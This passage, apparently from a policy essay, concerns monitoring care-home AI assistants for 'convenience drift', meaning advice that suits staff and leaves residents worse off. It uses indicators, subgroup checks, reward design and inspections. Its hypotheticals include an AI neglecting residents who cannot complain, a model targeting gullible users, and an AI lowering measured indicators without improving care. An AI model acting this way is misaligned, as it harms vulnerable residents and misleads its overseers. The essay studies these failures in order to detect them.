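Incident reports don't fill the gap. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports of harm or malfunction for only 5.2% of the AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. That figure is less reassuring because *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that much of the information in the FDA's database of such reports was missing, vague or misleading. Convenience drift would be especially hard to report this way, because a single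 late morning doesn't look like an incident.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to keep collecting and analysing safety data while a device is in use, and Great Britain tightened similar duties in June 2025. The EU's AI Act adds duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, which includes many medical devices. Once those duties apply, a care home using such a system would have to monitor it. If the home had reason to think the system endangered residents' health, it would have to suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities. This comes close to a tripwire, but the Act doesn't set a threshold for any indicator.

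A chain that wants a tripwire will therefore have to write one into its contract with the vendor. The contract should list the indicators and their limits, let the chain refuse updates, and require the vendor to keep earlier versions ready to run. It should also set a deadline, in hours, for restoring one.

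## What do these indicators miss, and what spoils them?

Suppose the chain that runs Ruth's home puts all of this in its contract, and a year passes without an alarm. Ruth's year could still be worse than the last. Carers now put her to bed at 19:00 instead of 21:00, before the night shift takes over, and get her up at 6:00 instead of 8:00. She still spends 11 hours in bed, so the bed sensor shows no change, but she misses the evening programmes she likes and sits in an empty dining room until breakfast.

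### Harms that change none of the six

When Ruth presses her call button, a voice assistant could ask what she needs and tell her someone will come soon. If she gives up and stops pressing, the log shows a call that ended without a visit. Carers would probably rate the assistant highly because it interrupts them less.

Humiliation can also leave no physical mark. Susan Fanning, who lives in a Virginia nursing home, told reporters that she once waited more than three hours in a wet incontinence brief, according to WVTF's *Virginia nursing homes are short-staffed* (2026). A single wait like that will rarely cause a pressure ulcer. Inspectors often treat these failures as minor. KFF's *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes* (2026) lists one home's slowness to answer call bells under problems that could have caused harm but didn't, a category that includes 93% of all the failures inspectors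 cited.

In *The National Imperative to Improve Nursing Home Quality* (2022), a National Academies committee advising the US government describes a questionnaire that covers more of what residents value. Researchers working for CMS developed it with ten headings: autonomy, comfort, security, meaningful activity, relationships, functional competence, enjoyment, privacy, dignity and spiritual well-being. Of the six indicators, social contact covers relationships, and the other five touch on comfort and competence. None would show that Ruth is bored, or that carers no longer ask which dress she wants to wear. The committee also notes that clinical measures agree only moderately with what residents and families report.

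### When an average hides a few residents

Suppose three of the 60 residents in Ruth's home have no visitors and can't use a call button. The AI learns that nobody objects when they stay in bed, and each of them ends up spending three more hours there a day. The home's average rises by:

3 residents × 3 hours ÷ 60 residents = 0.15 hours, or 9 minutes

A tripwire set at half an hour won't trigger. Checking the 12 residents without visitors separately would trigger it, because the average for that group, which includes these three, rises by 45 minutes.

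This works only if the evaluator groups residents the right way. If she had grouped them by age or diagnosis, the three might have ended up in different groups. An AI can also respond to details that nobody recorded. One model, for example, learned to target a gullible 2% of its users. For time in bed, the evaluator can get around this by comparing each resident's hours with that resident's earlier hours, because a three-hour change would stand out.

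Ulcers are too rare to reliably reveal neglect of a small, unidentified group of residents. Suppose the AI neglects 24 of the 1,200 residents in 20 homes (2%), and their ulcer rate triples from 8% to 24%. The expected total rises from 96 cases to 100, well within ordinary variation. If the evaluator knew who the 24 were, an alarm set at five or more cases among them would catch the rise 72% of the time, with a 4% chance of a false alarm. If she didn't know and tested 20 separate groups of that size, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 54%. Bharadwaj and Ali (2026), in *Demystifying Quality Metrics and Unveiling the True Measure of Quality of Care*, give the wide margins of error around rare events as one reason nursing homes are hard to compare.

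She should therefore choose a few groups in advance, such as residents who can't speak or who have no visitors. She could also run the frozen version of the AI on the same residents' records and follow the residents on whom the two versions disagree most. That would find the people whose treatment the updates had changed, without her having to guess what they have in common.

Subgroup analysis can't show how residents are faring if they are missing from the data. The National Academies committee pointed out that the claims-based measures on Care Compare covered only people in traditional Medicare, which left out members of private Medicare plans and many residents under 65.

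### How well do the indicators track care?

Hutchinson and colleagues reviewed the research on MDS indicators through 2008 and called the evidence for their validity and reliability inconclusive. They found 14 studies, all American. The largest, which covered 209 homes, found strong evidence for 12 of 38 indicators. But when it compared the homes' own assessments with those of trained research nurses, almost half the homes fell short of adequate agreement on some indicators.

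Weight loss was a fairly good indicator of mealtime care. Researchers watched meals for three days in homes with high and low rates of weight loss. In the homes with low rates, staff encouraged and chatted with a larger share of residents as they ate. But the homes with high rates also had more residents at risk of losing weight, so mealtime care may not explain the whole difference.

Pressure ulcers were a worse indicator of care. A study of 329 residents in 16 homes found that most aspects of ulcer care were the same whether a home had many ulcers or few. Homes with many ulcers used pressure-relieving surfaces more often and described wounds better in their notes. Staff in both groups recorded turning nearly every resident every two hours, but the researchers found that neither group did this routinely. If no home turned its residents properly, the study couldn't show what proper turning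 would have achieved.

More recent reviews are not much more encouraging. Osińska, Favez and Zúñiga (2022), in *Evidence for publicly reported quality indicators in residential long-term care*, found 99 health indicators that eight countries publish about their care homes, but little up-to-date evidence on whether they are valid or reliable. Only Australia's set scored at least 50% on all four parts of a standard checklist. Even in Australia, five reviewers considered pressure injuries and weight loss important and well supported by clinical evidence, but gave both only 5 out of 9 for how well the measures were specified (*Quality and safety in residential aged care*, 2023).

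Most of this research compares one home with another, but an evaluator looking for drift needs to know whether a home's figures get worse when its care does. Hutchinson and colleagues cite an expert's complaint that little research has tested this. Outside nurses and sensors can make up for poor records, but they can't show how much of a change in ulcers or weight is due to care.

### When good care makes the figures worse

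Some indicators make homes look worse for noticing problems. In one study that Hutchinson and colleagues describe, researchers interviewed residents of two homes, one with a high recorded rate of depression and one with a low rate. Probable depression was about equally common in both, and the recorded rates differed because the first home was better at spotting it.

Other indicators penalise homes for the residents they accept. Suppose Ruth's home has 60 residents, including six who were dying when they arrived. Four of those six lose a lot of weight, as do three of the other 54, so the home's rate is 7 ÷ 60, or 11.7%. If it had turned the dying away, its rate would have been 3 ÷ 54, or 5.6%, with the same care. Comparing the home with its own past avoids this problem unless its admissions change. If they do, someone from outside the home should record whether each new resident is near death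 on arrival, so that the evaluator can report the two groups separately.

Falls can also rise because carers are helping residents to walk more. If a chain went back to an earlier version of the AI after every rise in falls, it could remove the advice that got Ruth out of bed.

### Putting the indicators in the AI's reward

A developer might reason that if weight loss matters, the AI should learn to prevent it. The reward would then be something like:

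reward = staff approval − *w* × share of residents with significant weight loss

Here *w* is the weight the developer gives to the indicator. The AI will learn to do whatever lowers the figure, but that may not be what helps residents most.

Suppose a carer has half an hour to spare at lunch. Harold has lost 9% of his weight in six months, and Ruth has lost 13%. Help with lunch could keep Harold below the 10% threshold, but Ruth is already over it and will stay over it for months. An AI trained on this reward would send the carer to Harold every day. All the recorded weights would be accurate and the indicator would improve, while Ruth kept losing weight.

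If the AI worked on weight directly, residents' weight would also stop being evidence about the rest of their care. Weight loss is a useful warning partly because a home that rushes meals probably rushes other things too. An AI that targets weight can keep it steady while conversations and walks disappear.

The National Academies committee cites several studies in which self-reported measures became less closely related to other signs of good care after CMS began publishing homes' figures, while homes changed their documentation and coding. Some staff asked residents about pain only after giving them painkillers. In 2014 the New York Times looked at homes that were being monitored over their quality. Two-thirds had four or five stars for staffing and quality measures, which were largely self-reported, but more than 95% had only one or two stars from inspectors.

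There is still a good case for including some outcomes in the reward. An AI trained only on staff feedback has no reward tied directly to the resident's welfare, and if adding ulcers to the reward means that fewer people get them, residents are better off even if ulcers stop being useful as an independent indicator. In practice, though, outcomes are scarce. With one suggestion per resident each morning, Ruth's home would produce about 5,500 responses from carers in three months, and about two new ulcers. The developer would have to give each ulcer enormous weight for it to affect training, and the AI would then be learning largely from chance.

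A reasonable compromise is to train the AI on some indicators and hold others back. It could learn from time in bed and weight, which produce plenty of data, while the evaluator withholds the independent skin examinations, blood tests and interviews. If the trained indicators improve and the others don't, the AI has probably learned to improve the measurements without improving care, much as some nursing homes may have replaced the sedatives that CMS counted with ones it didn't.

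The vendor must also keep the held-back indicators out of its other decisions. If it builds ten versions of the AI and releases the one whose residents have the fewest ulcers, it has optimised for low ulcer counts even though ulcers were never part of the reward. Each alarm also gives the vendor some information, so the evaluator should tell the vendor that an alarm has gone off and what harm she found, but withhold the detailed results. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement in care homes.

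### Would other checks be faster?

Outcome indicators detect harm late, since the ulcer rate rises only after residents have ulcers. Someone could look for drift earlier by reading the AI's advice, talking to residents and families, or visiting without warning.

Reading the AI's advice is the fastest way to detect drift. A nurse who reviews 200 suggestions a month, at three minutes each, needs ten hours, and she could notice a trend toward later mornings before it harmed anyone. But she would depend on the vendor for the log and on the home for the context. If the same AI drafts the care notes, the notes may make its suggestions look sensible. She also can't tell from the log whether carers followed the advice.

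Of these methods, only interviews could reveal most of the harms described at the start of this section. According to the National Academies committee, even residents with moderate cognitive impairment can answer carefully worded questions about their symptoms and preferences. Large surveys are feasible, since *Resident- and Facility-Level Predictors of Resident-Reported Quality of Life in Assisted Living* (Shippee, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 11,684 people in Minnesota. Scores also seem stable enough to track. *Quality-of-Life Scores for Nursing Home Residents Are Stable Over Time* (Ng, Shippee and colleagues, 2021) followed Minnesota nursing home residents for a year and found that about 60% of the variation in overall scores came from lasting differences between people.

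The average scores in the assisted living survey were between 1.6 and 1.9 out of 2, which may mean that residents were content or that they were reluctant to complain about staff they depend on. Virginia's ombudsman for long-term care told WVTF that residents and families are often reluctant to report abuse, particularly if they fear retaliation. An interviewer from outside the home who promises anonymity will get franker answers. Relatives can speak for residents who can't, but they don't see what happens early in the morning. Short questions about the same day, such as "Did you get up when you wanted to?", would also rely less on residents' memory.

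Inspectors can notice things that logs and relatives miss, but arriving unannounced may not help them find more problems. Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, visited Dutch nursing homes first without warning and later by appointment. The unannounced visits didn't reveal more risks or different ones, but they gave a better picture of the care residents were getting. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* (2026) cites a Danish hospital trial that also found unannounced visits no better at detecting problems. For detecting convenience drift, the picture of everyday care matters most. An inspector who arrives at 18:30 can count how many residents are already in bed. LAO's *More After-Hours Nursing Home Surveys Coming Under Updated CMS Guidance* (2026) says CMS wants more consistent use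 of evening, night and weekend visits.

US inspections are too infrequent to serve as an alarm. Homes get a routine, unannounced inspection only every 9 to 15 months, and KFF found that 13% had waited longer. Since September 2026, homes with five stars and a good record have qualified for an inspection that takes about half the time, according to PALTmed (2026), an association of long-term care clinicians. Skilled Nursing News' *Lawmakers Sound Alarm on CMS’ New Risk-Based Survey* (2026) reports that in homes with up to 174 residents, two inspectors start with a sample of six. If they chose those six at random from the 60 people in Ruth's home, they would miss all three neglected residents 72% of the time.

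Inspections prompted by complaints are even less likely to find a slow decline. *What Gets Measured Gets Counted* (2025) explains that inspectors in Ontario following up a complaint or a serious incident don't usually check food and drink unless the case involves them. A small reduction, such as one fewer drinks round a day, is unlikely to prompt a complaint.

| Method | How soon it could show drift | Cost | Independence | What it misses |
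|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the AI's advice | Days | Low: a few hours of a nurse's time | Weak if the vendor supplies the log and the AI writes the notes | What carers did and how residents fared |
| Interviewing residents and families | Weeks | Moderate: trained interviewers | Good if interviewers come from outside and answers are anonymous | People who can't answer and have no visitors |
| Unannounced visits | The same day, but only if someone visits | High per visit | Good | Whatever happens between visits |
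| Outcome indicators | Days for time in bed; months for ulcers and weight | Low for existing claims; high for blood tests and skin examinations | Good with outside measurement | Boredom, humiliation and ignored wishes |

Ulcers and weight changes take time to appear, which is a good reason to read the AI's advice every month. Outcomes still need to be measured, because advice that looks harmless can leave a resident with a sore heel.

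### Measuring people who can't agree to it

All of these checks intrude on residents, and many residents can't consent to them. A bed sensor records how often Ruth gets up at night. A nurse has to undress her to examine her skin, and she may not understand why someone is putting a needle in her arm for a blood test.

Lahr, Schulze and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice*, prefer sensors such as radar to cameras, because radar doesn't produce images that identify people. They say staff must switch a sensor off if a patient who is able to decide refuses it. If the patient has advanced dementia, relatives and clinicians have to work out what the patient would have wanted. They recommend sensors only where the patient is likely to benefit, but they count indirect benefits, such as staff using their time better.

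A tripwire doesn't fit this rule neatly, because much of the benefit goes to other residents. If a fifth of residents are dehydrated, as in the DRIE study, 58 of the 290 people in a round of blood tests would find out about a treatable problem. The other 232 would have blood taken mostly for other people's sake. Testing seems defensible for someone who agrees or doesn't mind, but not for someone who pulls her arm away.

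Lahr and colleagues also want homes to store as little data as possible and delete it automatically, but an evaluator would like to keep the raw signal for years in case someone changes the sensor's settings. She could keep each resident's daily hours in bed and delete the raw signal after a few months, except for a small sample of residents whose representatives have agreed to longer storage.

A German study protocol from 2026, *Delirium superimposed on dementia in nursing homes*, has sensible rules for consent. A resident's legal representative must agree in writing, but the researchers stop an assessment if the resident shows by words or behaviour that she doesn't want it. They remove a movement sensor at once if it distresses her. A resident whose representative refuses the sensor can still take part in everything else.

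Respecting refusals affects who gets measured. In *Response Facilitation in Dementia Care* (2026), a Dutch sensor study, the families of 12 of the 33 otherwise eligible residents did not give consent. An evaluator should report how many people are missing and follow the same residents before and after an update, because otherwise a change in who takes part could look like a change in care.

Monitoring can also do harm that the six indicators don't capture. In *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance* (2025), researchers asked people with dementia about a system that would read their emotions. One man said a camera tracking him would make him want to go somewhere else. A sensor installed to detect neglect could even contribute to it. Lahr and colleagues warn that residents may have less contact with staff if staff come only when an alarm sounds.

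### In defence of convenience

People who build or use care AI may object that convenience is the wrong thing to worry about. A carer who isn't rushing has time to sit with Ruth at lunch. KFF found that 27% of homes with low staffing had failures that put residents in immediate jeopardy, compared with 10% of homes with high staffing. The National Council on Aging's *New Research Outlines the Promises and Risks of AI Use* (2026), which concerns care in people's own homes, also presents AI as potentially helpful as well as harmful. The Japanese homes with monitoring robots, which presumably spared staff some effort, had fewer pressure ulcers.

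This objection is largely correct. Less work for staff is no evidence of harm, which is why the definition of convenience drift requires that residents be worse off. Whether residents benefit depends on how the saved time is used. Suppose an AI that drafts notes saves six carers half an hour each per day. That frees three hours, or three minutes for each of the 60 residents. If carers spend the time with residents, observers should see more conversation. If the chain instead cuts three hours from the rota, the carers may like the software just as much, but residents will have gained nothing.

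Cases are harder to judge when convenience helps some residents at another's expense. When Ruth stays in bed until 10:30, two carers have twenty minutes to help other residents eat breakfast. The residents' average weight might improve even as Ruth loses strength. Indicators for individual residents could show both effects, but not whether the exchange was fair. That depends partly on whether Ruth minds. According to ConsumerAffairs' August 2026 summary of reports from the National Council on Aging, an AI may identify a course of action as efficient even though it doesn't reflect what the person wants. Someone should ask Ruth, or her son if she can't say. If she likes staying in bed, the carers may only need to make sure she walks later in the day. If she doesn't, they could rotate which resident waits.
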